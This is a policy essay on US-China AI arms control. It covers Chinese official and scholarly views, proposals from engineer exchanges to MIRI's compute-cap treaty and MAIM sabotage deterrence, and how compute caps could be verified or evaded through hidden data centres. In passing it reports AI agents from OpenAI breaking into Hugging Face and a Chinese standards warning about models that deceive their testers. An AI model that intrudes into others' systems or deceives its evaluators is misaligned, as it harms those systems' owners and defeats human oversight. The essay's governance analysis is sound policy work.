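One theory holds that a country gains power by mastering a leading technology before its rivals. Su and Jia reply that the technology also has to spread through the economy, and that electricity took about 50 years to do much for productivity. Nuclear technology came out of secret laboratories and has a few well-defined uses, whereas AI developers depend heavily on open-source work and nobody can say in advance where AI will prove useful. Su and Jia think AI is more like solar power in this respect, and that nuclear-style secrecy would destroy much of its value.

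In Su and Jia's comparison, a nuclear inspector knows what he is looking for but may not know where it is hidden. With AI, they see "shared ignorance", in which neither regulators nor developers can predict what the danger will be or where it will appear. The nuclear powers could compete and still cooperate to stop the bomb from spreading, because they knew which outcome they wanted to avoid. Su and Jia think AI rivals have not agreed on such an outcome.

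The politics also differ. The United States and the Soviet Union led separate blocs that hardly traded with each other, whereas the Chinese and American economies are closely connected and many other countries and companies have a stake in AI. Su and Jia fear that a bargain between the superpowers would ignore these other countries and companies. They also warn that a treaty modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty would remind poorer countries that the original restricts latecomers. Some governments might then hurry to develop AI before the rules could stop them.

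Su and Jia accuse American hawks of promoting Cold War analogies to win support at home for a hard line on China. Their main example of the resulting policy is Biden's AI Diffusion Rule. They see DeepSeek's open models as evidence that such a blockade does not work.

Su and Jia instead propose measures that are much less like arms control. They say scholars should explain the real risks to the public and separate present harms from distant ones, while officials should make decisions openly and avoid policies driven by fear. They also want states, companies and researchers to gradually turn the many national experiments, such as risk grading and audits, into common international rules. For public discussion, they suggest calmer comparisons, including the internet, biotechnology, the steam engine, food safety and aspartame, a sweetener used in many different products.

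Some of those comparisons support stricter control than their authors seem to want. Biotechnology has an arms control treaty, although the treaty has no inspectors. Food safety depends on officials who can enter private factories and close them. Su and Jia make a good case against copying the IAEA, but they compare AI only with nuclear technology, so they do not show that the model used for chemical or biological weapons would fail.

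There is also a tension in Su and Jia's position on chips. They want governments to control the important components through which AI spreads and to leave finished applications alone. Advanced chips are the obvious component, and the Diffusion Rule covered them. Su and Jia may therefore object less to chip controls than to one country imposing them on its rival.

The "shared ignorance" argument was stronger in 2025, when Su and Jia wrote that AI had not yet had a great crisis. AI still has had nothing comparable to the Cuban missile crisis, but OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face, so both governments have seen at least one danger in practice. Their remaining ignorance is a good reason to exchange accident reports.

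### Who speaks for the state

Su and Jia received money from China's national social science fund, but that does not make their article government policy. Ministers and spokespeople state the official position, and they have said different things to different audiences.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a long warning about AI on 13 September 2026 in a magazine run by the Cyberspace Administration of China. According to The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*, his greatest worry is that "hostile forces" could use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours and divide Chinese society. He also fears that foreign intelligence agencies will use AI to collect state secrets and find flaws in Chinese systems. According to *China avertizează asupra riscurilor AI* ("China warns of AI risks") (Dima, 2026), a Romanian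 summary of a Guardian article, he named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as threats to Chinese networks.

Chen takes AI seriously as a security danger but does not conclude that China should slow down. He calls innovation "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement", in Cowhig's translation (*2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, 2026). He also complains that countries that lead in AI cite national security to restrict technology and monopolise standards. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University quoted by Dima, thinks Beijing approaches AI safety as a contest with adversaries, not as a humanitarian problem.

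The Foreign Ministry sounded more dismissive the next day. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). In English this sounds like a denial that AI is dangerous, but the Chinese wording is less clear. In etnet's *中國外交部：散播人工智能威脅敘事不符合任何一方利益* (2026) ("Chinese Foreign Ministry: spreading AI threat narratives serves nobody's interest"), Guo objects to "all kinds of threat narratives", which could be about AI, China or both.

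The question Guo was answering makes the second meaning plausible. A reporter had asked about calls to slow AI development, including one in an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The essay also called a Chinese lead in AI a "grave danger" and asked Washington to keep its limits on chip sales, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Forbes BiH's *Kina odbacuje pozive na usporavanje razvoja AI-ja* ("China rejects calls to slow AI development") notes that Guo did not comment directly on slowing down. The same day, the standards committee TC260 published its warning about models that deceive their testers. Beijing was therefore rejecting an American plan that included restrictions on China, and there is little sign that it was denying the danger.

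Other officials have come closer to the language of arms control. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang made his "gray rhino" remark about reckless competition in Davos in January 2025, and also said there that a driver needs working brakes before he can accelerate with confidence. The Straits Times reported that Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting in June 2026 that military AI could upset strategic stability and escalate conflicts. Both men spoke for the government, but neither named a limit that China would accept.

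Fu Ying can speak more freely because she no longer holds office. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Military Implications* (2019) quotes her as writing that year that people should discuss only the AI technologies they already knew about. Zheng's *China-US relations* reports that she later told a forum at Tsinghua that experts considered AI weapons inevitable and that countries urgently needed an inclusive international committee to write norms for them. By February 2026 she was urging cooperation on catastrophic risks. Her change of mind is good evidence of how far opinion among well-connected Chinese has moved, though it does not commit the government.

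In 2019, the association that quoted her compared military AI to electricity, which no country could be banned from using. It thought an agreement to control algorithms was "unlikely to materialize" while the great powers were on such bad terms, but it still called for a legal framework for military AI and for confidence-building measures.

Even scholars who publish together disagree. In the June 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues, Qi Haotian of Peking University suggests making military AI a core subject of security talks with Washington, "on a par with nuclear weapons and strategic stability". Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's CISS advises the two countries to build on principles they already share and not to rush into substantive military talks, because they lack trust and cannot easily verify compliance. CISS does research for the Foreign Ministry, so officials there probably consider its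 scholars' views. But if the ministry had already settled on Qi's position, CISS would probably not have published Sun's advice beside it.

### What China could gain

The easiest argument for arms control is that terrorists and criminals could use AI to attack China as well as other countries. An engineered pathogen released abroad could reach Chinese cities within days. Xiao considers misuse by non-state actors the most promising subject for early cooperation. She suggests that the US and Chinese governments agree on which infrastructure deserves protection and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities.

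A sceptic in Beijing could answer that AI misuse is a police matter, and that China does not need to discuss AI the way it discusses missiles because it already controls what its chatbots may say and cooperates with foreign police against terrorism. Those measures may be enough for fraud or phishing, but Chinese regulators have no authority over an American model that helps someone make a pathogen, and they cannot recall a Chinese open-weight model once foreigners have downloaded it. An agreement between governments could at least oblige each to supervise its own developers.

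China's networks are also exposed, and Chinese defenders cannot use Mythos to look for flaws in them. According to Dima, researchers in California have described a hacking tool that could take over millions of WeChat accounts. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of sending its users' requests to Claude, including images from Chinese military surveillance. If that is true, Moonshot passed some of China's secrets to an American company.

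But a country that feels exposed may decide to arm itself. Kyle Chan of Brookings interprets Chen's essay partly as a call for Beijing to move faster in using AI to find its own weaknesses. Whether that would work depends on whether better AI will help defenders repair software faster than it helps attackers break in, a technical question nobody has settled. If it helps defenders more, China could protect itself by catching up. If it helps attackers more, catching up would give China better weapons without making its hospitals and banks safe, and mutual restraint would be worth more.

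Qi offers a military reason that applies especially to China. AI could help the stronger nuclear power find the other side's missiles and submarines, and tempt it to strike first. The weaker side might then fear that it had to use its weapons or lose them. China relies on hiding a smaller arsenal, so it has more to lose from better reconnaissance and would benefit from a limit on using AI to track nuclear forces.

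But Washington would have little reason to agree to such a limit, and neither side could easily check compliance, because the same software tracks fishing boats and submarines. China can also respond by building more missiles, which it is already doing. That makes its arsenal harder to destroy but gives the United States another reason to improve its reconnaissance and missile defences.

The Communist Party's wish for control gives it another reason to worry about AI. The party is alarmed by automated accounts that spread rumours, so it ought to be more alarmed by a system that its operators cannot stop. It could also order companies to obey a limit more easily than Washington could. But Chinese leaders may believe that their existing powers over companies are sufficient, and inviting foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres would mean giving up some control. Those powers would not prevent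 accidents that start abroad, however. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an American company, and a similar accident could hit a Chinese company even if Chinese regulators had done nothing wrong.

Finally, China could help write the rules if it acts early. Timing mattered under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises as nuclear powers only states that exploded a device before 1 January 1967. China qualified because it tested in 1964, while India, which tested in 1974, did not.

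Chinese strategists could conclude from this either that China should take part while the rules are still open, or that it should wait until it has reached the level at which it wants the line drawn. Waiting is risky because a serious accident could lead Washington and its allies to write rules in a hurry without China. Beijing may hope to avoid the choice by building support for its own rules through the World AI Cooperation Organization, but no other country with frontier developers has signed the agreement.

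### What China could lose

Chinese critics mainly fear that an agreement would make China's lag in AI permanent. According to Forbes BiH, Global Times described Amodei's plan as choking China's development to widen the gap and only then offering conditional talks about slowing down. That summary is hostile to Amodei, who also wrote that democracies should try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, but it describes McGuire's recommendations fairly accurately.

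The fear is well founded if both countries have to stop where they are, but weaker if they agree on a common ceiling. If American companies stopped at the level of their best current models and Chinese companies could keep working until they reached it, China would gain equality. American chip controls could still prevent it from getting there, and American companies might have better models in private than they admit to. A Chinese negotiator would therefore want access to chips, or some way to check American laboratories, before accepting a ceiling. But these objections are to particular terms, which China could negotiate.

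Inspections could expose both chip smuggling and commercial secrets. Inspectors who counted the chips in a Chinese data centre might find Nvidia products that had entered the country in breach of American law, and the United States could then use an AI safety agreement to trace smugglers. American developers probably have more commercial secrets to lose, because their best models are ahead and a Chinese rival could learn more from a visit. Inspection rules can address these worries. The chemical weapons treaty, for example, lets a host country cover sensitive equipment and log off computers during the most intrusive inspections. China already accepts routine chemical inspections, so it would need a better reason than a general concern for secrecy to refuse AI inspections.

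The economic cost could be large. More than 500 million Chinese people had used AI applications by mid-2026, according to Cowhig, and the government aims to bring AI into science, factories, schools, hospitals and public administration through its "AI Plus" programme. According to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), China's latest five-year plan includes a call to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development".

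A limit on the largest training runs would leave most of that programme intact. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University, another contributor to the collection by Xiao and colleagues, argues that China concentrates on spreading AI through the economy, while American policy depends on breakthroughs by a few companies. He notes that Chinese strategy documents do not use the term artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can learn and reason across different fields. If he is right, a limit on frontier models would constrain the United States more than China. But Daniel Remler thinks China is behind at the frontier because it lacks compute. In that case the limit might not favour China, which would be giving up larger models that it would build if it had the chips.

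Many Chinese experts also doubt that the United States would keep its side of an agreement. *How Can the U.S. Engage China in Arms Control?* (2026), published by the Arms Control Association, includes a Chinese perspective that accuses Washington of never having taken Chinese concerns seriously. Such critics can point to the Trump administration, which dropped the Geneva dialogue, scrapped the Diffusion Rule four months after Biden published it and reversed American votes at the UN. In September 2026 Trump called demands for the government to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to KPBS, and two months later he announced joint guardrails with Xi.

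Governments mostly negotiate arms control with rivals they distrust, so distrust does not rule it out, but it affects which agreements are worth having. China would suffer if it dismantled something or cancelled years of training and a later US president walked away, but it would lose almost nothing by exchanging incident warnings for as long as the Americans cooperated. Perry World House has begun looking for measures on AI and nuclear risk that Beijing might accept and that different American leaders could support. That breadth of support would partly protect the measures from a change of president. Chinese officials can also expect Americans to raise the talks that Beijing suspended in 2024 and the calls it did not answer in 2023.

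The last objection is that nobody has agreed what to limit. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association quoted a British scholar, Kenneth Payne, on the difficulty of defining the technology and monitoring compliance. Su and Jia's point about "shared ignorance" is a broader version of this objection. The Biological Weapons Convention avoids part of the problem by banning a purpose instead of listing forbidden germs. It prohibits holding any germs in types or quantities that peaceful work cannot justify. A similar rule could forbid governments from letting their companies release a model that gives substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. Negotiators would still have to agree on a test for "substantial".

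Beijing has also weakened this objection by proposing export controls in October 2026 that include numerical thresholds for large models. The thresholds are crude, and Chinese officials wrote them to regulate exports, not to mark the point at which a model becomes dangerous. But Beijing was able to define which models would need an export licence, so it can also define which ones China and the United States should discuss.

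### Facts and priorities

Better evidence could settle some of these disagreements. Others would remain even if every Chinese expert accepted the same estimates.

| Argument | What evidence could show | What leaders would still have to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists could use AI against China | How much a model helps someone who lacks training | How much openness to give up for safety |
| China's networks are exposed | Whether AI helps attackers more than defenders | Little, if attackers clearly benefit more |
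| AI could endanger China's nuclear forces | How well AI can find hidden missiles | Whether to answer with limits or more missiles |
| Control at home matters to the Party | Whether operators can reliably stop their models | Whether foreign inspectors are a worse loss of control |
| Early rules favour those who write them | How soon China could catch up | Whether to settle now or wait for better terms |
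| A limit would freeze the lag | Whether China could reach the ceiling | How much the lead is worth compared with safety |
| Inspections would expose secrets | What inspectors need to see | Which secrets matter most |
| Limits would harm the economy | How much growth depends on frontier models | How much growth to risk |
| Washington might not keep its word | How easily either side could detect a breach | How much risk of betrayal to accept |
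| There is no agreed object to limit | Whether tests can identify dangerous models | Where to draw the line |

China can investigate several of the factual questions without waiting for the United States. Its laboratories can test how much a model would help an untrained person make a pathogen, and whether operators can shut an agent down. If those tests showed serious risks, the case for limits would not depend on believing Amodei. Chinese officials who suspect a trap in American warnings would probably find Chinese results more persuasive.

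The value of leading in AI is harder to settle with evidence. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", in a remark quoted by War on the Rocks, and Chen describes AI as the main arena of global technological competition. A Chinese leader who believed them might accept a small chance of disaster for a good chance of catching up, even if he fully understood the danger.

China could treat terrorist misuse, accidents and AI in nuclear command as matters of arms control without giving up its attempt to catch up. Doing so would serve its own interests, and the usual objections about China's lag and economic growth hardly apply. The case for a limit on training is much less certain. Such a limit would be in China's interest if Chinese companies still had room to advance up to it and if Beijing could verify that American companies had stopped. Without both conditions, a Chinese leader would accept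 a limit only if they thought the danger was very great.

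## Proposals for an agreement and the problem of checking it

Existing proposals for a US-China agreement on AI range from regular meetings of engineers to a treaty that would stop companies from training larger models. One relies mainly on threats of sabotage. The stricter a proposal's limits, the more each government needs to know about what happens in the other's data centres.

### Sharing methods without a bargain

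MacCarthy and Schonander make the most modest proposal, which is for specialists from government agencies in both countries to meet regularly and explain how they test models before release and keep them under control. They would discuss hacking, errors that could catastrophically damage infrastructure, and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. The two sides would not trade concessions.

MacCarthy and Schonander borrow the word "parallel" from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment to describe an approach in which each government adopts a safeguard because it finds it useful, whether or not the other does the same. They see the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons as an example. In their view, Biden and Xi negotiated when and how to announce the policy, but each would have kept to it anyway.

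An exchange of this kind hardly needs verification, because neither country relies on the other to comply. China would learn from American testing without putting its own models at a disadvantage. But it would risk revealing how weak some of its tests are, and Washington might use the meetings to press it on open-weight models, though MacCarthy and Schonander advise against doing so. Kimmel's small poll of experts found some support for a narrow agenda. The experts rated weapons risks, biosecurity controls on models, non-state actors and nuclear risk highest for value and feasibility combined.

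Parallel action works only for safeguards that a country would adopt on its own. It does not help a company or government that would slow down only if its rivals did too.

### Red lines and a crisis mechanism

Paul Triolo proposes that the two governments define red lines on five subjects: AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, the theft of models, and use by third parties such as terrorists. They would also set up a mechanism for managing a crisis when someone crosses a red line. MacCarthy and Schonander, who report the idea, think it is more than the next phase of talks can reasonably achieve.

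The five lines would affect the two countries unequally. A line on model theft would mostly restrain Chinese developers, whom Washington already accuses of distilling American models, while a line on cyber operations would restrain both countries' intelligence services. China might therefore accept the first in return for the second, which would give its own networks some protection. But it would also risk giving Washington an agreed standard by which to condemn Chinese companies.

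How hard it would be to check compliance would depend on what each line prohibited. Both governments could see that an attack had shut down a power grid, though they might argue for months about who had ordered it. A line that depended on the attacker's purpose would be even harder to check. Kimmel says neither side of the 2015 cyber agreement trusted the other to judge "intent".

### Pacing the frontier

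More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in 2026 asking the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which the Washington think tank published before the September talks, proposed five things for the two governments to work towards:

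- a "red phone" for urgent AI safety concerns;
- a definition of a "genuine security threat" serious enough to justify slowing down;
- a working group on how each country uses tests and restrictions to control the pace;
- a declaration that research on keeping AI aligned with human aims and under control should be public;
- a joint statement by Trump and Xi on the danger of losing control.

In September the governments agreed on further talks and on an incident channel, which roughly matches the first item. They did not publish a joint statement or a definition of a threat. Bessent had already said on 8 September that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

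The phrase "genuine security threat" came from a Chinese state television post, which many observers took as a signal of Beijing's conditions for the talks. The post called for distinguishing such threats from ordinary technological competition. It also called for Washington to show that any rules bound American companies, with published procedures and outside audits. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly met the condition on binding its own companies, because Washington restricted American models in 2026 and exempted open Chinese models from its new framework for releases. That seems too generous, because the framework was secret and the Illinois law the Center cites does not require independent audits until January 2028.

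China could gain more from pacing than its officials tend to assume, because slowing frontier AI development would restrain the leader first and give Chinese companies time to catch up. The think tank adds that Beijing probably fears a rogue system from a hurried American company more than one from its own developers. The risk for China is that a working group on pacing might later turn into a negotiation on caps.

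Publishing the safety research would require companies in both countries to give away some of their work. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States could benefit even if only Americans published, because Chinese developers might build the methods into models that anyone can download. It also says that better alignment gives no lasting competitive advantage, which is doubtful. Training chatbots on human ratings of their answers began as alignment research, and it helped make chatbots commercially successful. Companies would probably resist publishing methods that also improve their products.

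### A treaty that caps training

Proposals for a worldwide limit on training are at least three years old. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed from the nuclear and chemical treaties to draft a moratorium on dangerous AI development. The most detailed recent version comes from researchers at MIRI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft measures training in floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that a chip performs, and sets these main rules:

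- No company may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- For training between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be at a declared site open to inspection.
- Each government must list these chips within 120 days and update the list at least every 90 days.
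- Governments must also stop research that would advance AI towards superintelligence.

The United States and China would form the first executive council, and each could veto decisions made by the council's technical body. Governments could respond to violations by imposing sanctions and, eventually, by disrupting the offending project.

China would get a seat equal to America's. It would probably also get better access to chips, because the draft presumes approval for chip sales between members. The Strategist doubted in 2023 that Washington could persuade Beijing to help build a non-proliferation system while running export controls aimed at China. The draft would partly resolve that conflict, but selling chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both council members, so Washington could still hold back China's chip industry.

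Companies could keep running models that they had trained before the treaty took effect, and the best of those are American, although Scher and colleagues count the loss of the American lead among the treaty's drawbacks. The treaty would stop the United States from extending its lead, but it would also make it very hard for China to close the gap. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about three times the computation that the treaty would allow, so it could not legally train another like it from scratch. China's nuclear diplomats refuse this kind of limit, and Kimmel warns that Beijing may read proposals to limit computing power as a covert way to contain China.

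Other drafts set very different caps. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a draft that would reserve training above 10²³ operations for a joint international laboratory and ban it above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare four more recent proposals, whose outright bans start at thresholds from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. China's draft export controls use 10²⁶, a hundred times MIRI's limit. MIRI's researchers chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous. They accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist and suggest starting with confidence-building and openness.

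### Threatening to disable a rival's project

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a scheme that could begin without a treaty. Each major power would watch its rivals' AI projects and threaten to sabotage any that might give one country complete dominance. Sabotage would range from covert interference with training to cyberattacks and, at the extreme, bombing data centres.

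*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a country that alone had superintelligence might be able to overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and that its rivals, unable to trust it to hold back, would have reason to stop the project first. They could do so because a frontier data centre is large, hot and hard to bury. If everyone expects this, the paper concludes, no government should gamble on a bid for dominance. Its clearest trigger for stopping a project is a "recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own.

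China would gain a way to block American dominance without matching American chips or admitting inspectors. But it would also endorse a doctrine under which the United States could attack Chinese data centres. China would be the target less often while it trails the United States, but that would change if it caught up.

Critics doubt that the threat would work as nuclear deterrence does. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is a clear red line. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* concludes that the scheme does not yet meet the established conditions for stable deterrence, which include a clearly communicated line and a credible threat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can tolerate some ambiguity. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack on the power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested them.

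Their reply is weaker for research inside a company. Everyone can see a blackout, but an intelligence agency would have to judge from outside whether AI systems were doing most of a laboratory's research or all of it. David Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's treaty, fears that a recursion could finish in days or weeks, too fast for a response. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections are of months or years.

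Iskander Rehman of the RAND Corporation and his colleagues warn that a country might attack too early because of poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence carries this risk. A race would indeed create suspicion, but a doctrine that approves of striking first would make it easier to act on. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if developers protected their projects well against hacking and sabotage, only missiles would be left as a threat. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise against drastically strengthening these protections. That advice is hard to follow because some measures that keep out foreign saboteurs also keep out criminals who want to steal the model.

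Supporters of the treaty and supporters of deterrence agree on more than it seems. MIRI's draft allows for disruption as a last resort, and Hendrycks and Khoja hope that mutual threats will lead to inspections and enforceable agreements. Both plans require each side to find out what the other is building.

### What an inspector could see

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to count. Koopmanschap and Barten divide controlling them into three tasks: finding the chips that already exist, tracking new ones from the factory, and making sure that known chips are not used for anything forbidden.

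Tracking new chips is feasible because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the special memory that AI chips use, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto chips. A registry could give each chip an ID at the factory and record every sale and move. Inspectors would also have to enter China's chip factories, which are less advanced but don't depend on TSMC.

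Existing chips are much harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but located data centres holding only about 15 per cent of the total. Its search covered only large sites, so a government could do better. Koopmanschap and Barten think roughly a million chips might still be unaccounted for. Some of those in China probably entered in breach of American export law, and their owners are unlikely to register them without an amnesty.

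Satellites can find the largest sites by their cooling equipment. In one test, a computer program identified every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one. The table below shows why missing smaller sites matters for a low cap. The electricity figures scale up the 10 megawatts that Koopmanschap and Barten give for 10,000 H100s. The last column extends a calculation by Scher and colleagues, who estimate that 16 H100s working at half their top speed would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. That column leaves out the losses from linking more chips.

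| Size of hidden site, in H100s | Electricity | What might give it away | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 megawatts | Its size and power use | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling plant unusual for so small a building | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Little; hospitals and supermarkets have similar cooling | 12 days |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | Almost nothing; it fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months |
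| 16 | Less than 0.02 megawatts | Nothing visible from outside | 2 years |

Electricity records are of limited help because paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily, as a 10-megawatt site does. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think inspectors could rule out that a government was deliberately hiding a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They caution that their 10-megawatt limit rests on a single public study, and that intelligence agencies may see more.

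A lower cap is therefore harder to check. A hidden site of 10,000 H100s could break MIRI's limit in just over a day, but it would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ operations, the highest cap in the comparison. Satellites would probably be enough to check compliance with the higher cap, but that cap would allow models trained with a thousand times more computation than MIRI's limit does, which MIRI's researchers would consider far too dangerous.

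Satellites could not detect some violations. A better training method may be a few pages of code or an idea in a researcher's head. A stolen model fits on portable drives, and a registry of chips does not show which models people have copied. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to police research. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research.

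### Which methods exist now

An inspector inside a declared data centre could check much more than a satellite could. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of verification, some on the chip, some on the equipment around it and some that rely on people. Several independent layers would make cheating harder, because a cheat who got past one could still be caught by another.

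| Method | What it can show | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large sites and their cooling | In use |
| Chip registry | Where declared chips should be | Possible with existing records, but no treaty has one |
| Inspectors, cameras and seals | Whether the declared chips are present and switched on | Routine at nuclear sites, not yet at data centres |
| Power sensors | Whether chips seem to be training a model | Laboratory measurements |
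| Network taps | What data entered and left | Design for a demonstration device |
| Repeating part of a declared job | Whether the declaration was honest | Proposed, with details still to settle |
| Reporting by the chip itself | How much computation it has done | Not ready for a treaty |

Power sensors are promising because training and answering users' questions tend to load a chip in different patterns. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the electric current that an Nvidia H200 drew during training, ordinary use and non-AI work. The recordings include training hidden within declared ordinary use, which an inspector would need to detect. But the measurements came from a chip with sensors attached, while an inspector would have to check thousands of chips whose owner might be trying to disguise the pattern.

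Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a tap on every cable that carries data into or out of a data centre. The tap would record a hash of the data, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. An inspector could later demand the original data, check that it matched the code and examine it at a secure facility. The design splits the light in the cables with passive parts, so neither country has to trust a processor that the other has made. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The taps would not detect an employee carrying data out on a drive.

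The most direct check is to repeat a computing job. An operator would declare what a group of chips had done, and inspectors would rerun a sample of that work and compare the results. The inspectors would need the code and data, which companies guard closely, so the reruns would have to take place where neither the inspectors nor their governments could copy anything.

Chips that reported their own use would be the most convenient method, because they would require fewer inspector visits. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on tools that are not yet good enough, including on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip mechanisms that could withstand secret tampering by a capable state. Any agreement signed soon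 would have to rely mainly on inspectors in data centres.

### Checking a cap of 10²⁴ operations

Suppose both governments adopt MIRI's cap, and a Chinese company declares a data centre with 10,000 H100s or their equivalent. The company says the chips only run an existing chatbot. American inspectors check the serial numbers against the registry, seal the racks, and install cameras and sensors on the power supply.

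Running at half speed, these chips could perform about 7.7 × 10²⁵ operations in the 90 days between updates of the register. Suppose the company's records account convincingly for 95 per cent of that. The remaining 5 per cent comes to 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to train nearly four forbidden models. Inspectors would have to account for almost 99 per cent of the operations to rule out a single forbidden model by adding up totals.

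Inspectors would do better to make forbidden training impractical. Training a large model requires many chips to exchange data quickly, while a chatbot can answer different users on separate small groups of chips. MIRI's draft would let inspectors limit the connections between groups, which should make secret training slow and easier to notice. The company operating the chips would lose some flexibility, and American data centres would have to accept the same limits from Chinese inspectors.

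The cap would weaken even if everyone kept to it. Scher and colleagues report that better algorithms have cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. The table applies that rate to a model that needs 10²⁴ operations when the treaty starts.

| Years after the treaty starts | Operations needed for the same ability | Time on 16 unmonitored H100s |
|---|---|---|
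| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |

After four years, someone with 16 H100s could take nine days to train a model the treaty was meant to prevent. The training would still take just over 10²² operations, so it would need the inspectors' approval, but nobody would be monitoring the chips. A year later it would fall below that threshold and need no approval. Negotiators could lower the limit on unmonitored chips by the same factor each year, but after three years it would be less than one H100. Governments would then have to monitor individual chips, and later perhaps home computers, which Scher and colleagues say would be wrong even if it worked.

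A single discovery could also remove much of the safety margin at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. Another advance of that size would reduce the two years in the first row to a little over three months.

This is why MIRI's draft restricts research as well as training. The restriction might work better than it sounds, because researchers who could not run large experiments would probably discover less, and the threefold trend comes from years when they could run them. But a secret team that improved its algorithms would be very hard to detect, and the improvement would help it most on the small groups of chips that nobody monitors. A cap can fairly reliably provide a few years of delay, but after that its success depends on controlling research.

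### Cheating, lost benefits and the closed state

Many American opponents of AI arms control expect China to cheat. Supporters reply that a treaty would not depend on trust. Under MIRI's draft, each government would continue spying, could demand surprise inspections with the council's approval, and would have inspectors at the other's declared sites. Governments also do not need to catch every violation, as long as they catch those that would help the cheater early enough to respond.

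That reply is stronger if the cap is high. At 10²⁷ operations, a useful violation would take a very large site or several years. At 10²⁴, a hidden site of 1,000 chips would reach the cap in only 12 days, so the sceptics are right that today's methods could miss it. Chinese officials would have the same reason to worry about a hidden American site. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home, and what they would do after discovering a violation.

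Kimmel reports a related complaint that Beijing could draw out negotiations while it kept developing AI. He proposes starting with subjects on which both countries already want results. That makes sense for information on weapons risks. In talks on a cap, delay could help or hurt either side, since American companies would also keep developing AI.

The second objection is that the world would give up the benefits of better models, which might help find a drug or design a cheaper battery. Scher and colleagues concede the loss, but their draft lets people keep using existing models and allows exceptions for medical technology and self-driving vehicles. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify the loss. Many experts put the chance at around that level, but others put it far lower, and someone who thought it was one in 10,000 could reasonably refuse a halt lasting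 decades. The objection hardly applies to the exchange of testing methods or the red lines, which would leave nearly all useful AI work alone.

MIRI's restrictions would also give governments new powers over researchers and data centres, which an authoritarian government could abuse. Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would concentrate power far more. That may be true, but Chinese researchers would have less protection than American ones if their government used the treaty to watch them.

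Finally, an agreement might favour the less open country. American companies publish reports, journalists investigate them and employees can go to court, so an American violation would probably leak. A Chinese engineer who told foreign inspectors about a secret project could go to prison. Dodge and Hochberg similarly argue that courts and agencies would hold Washington to its word.

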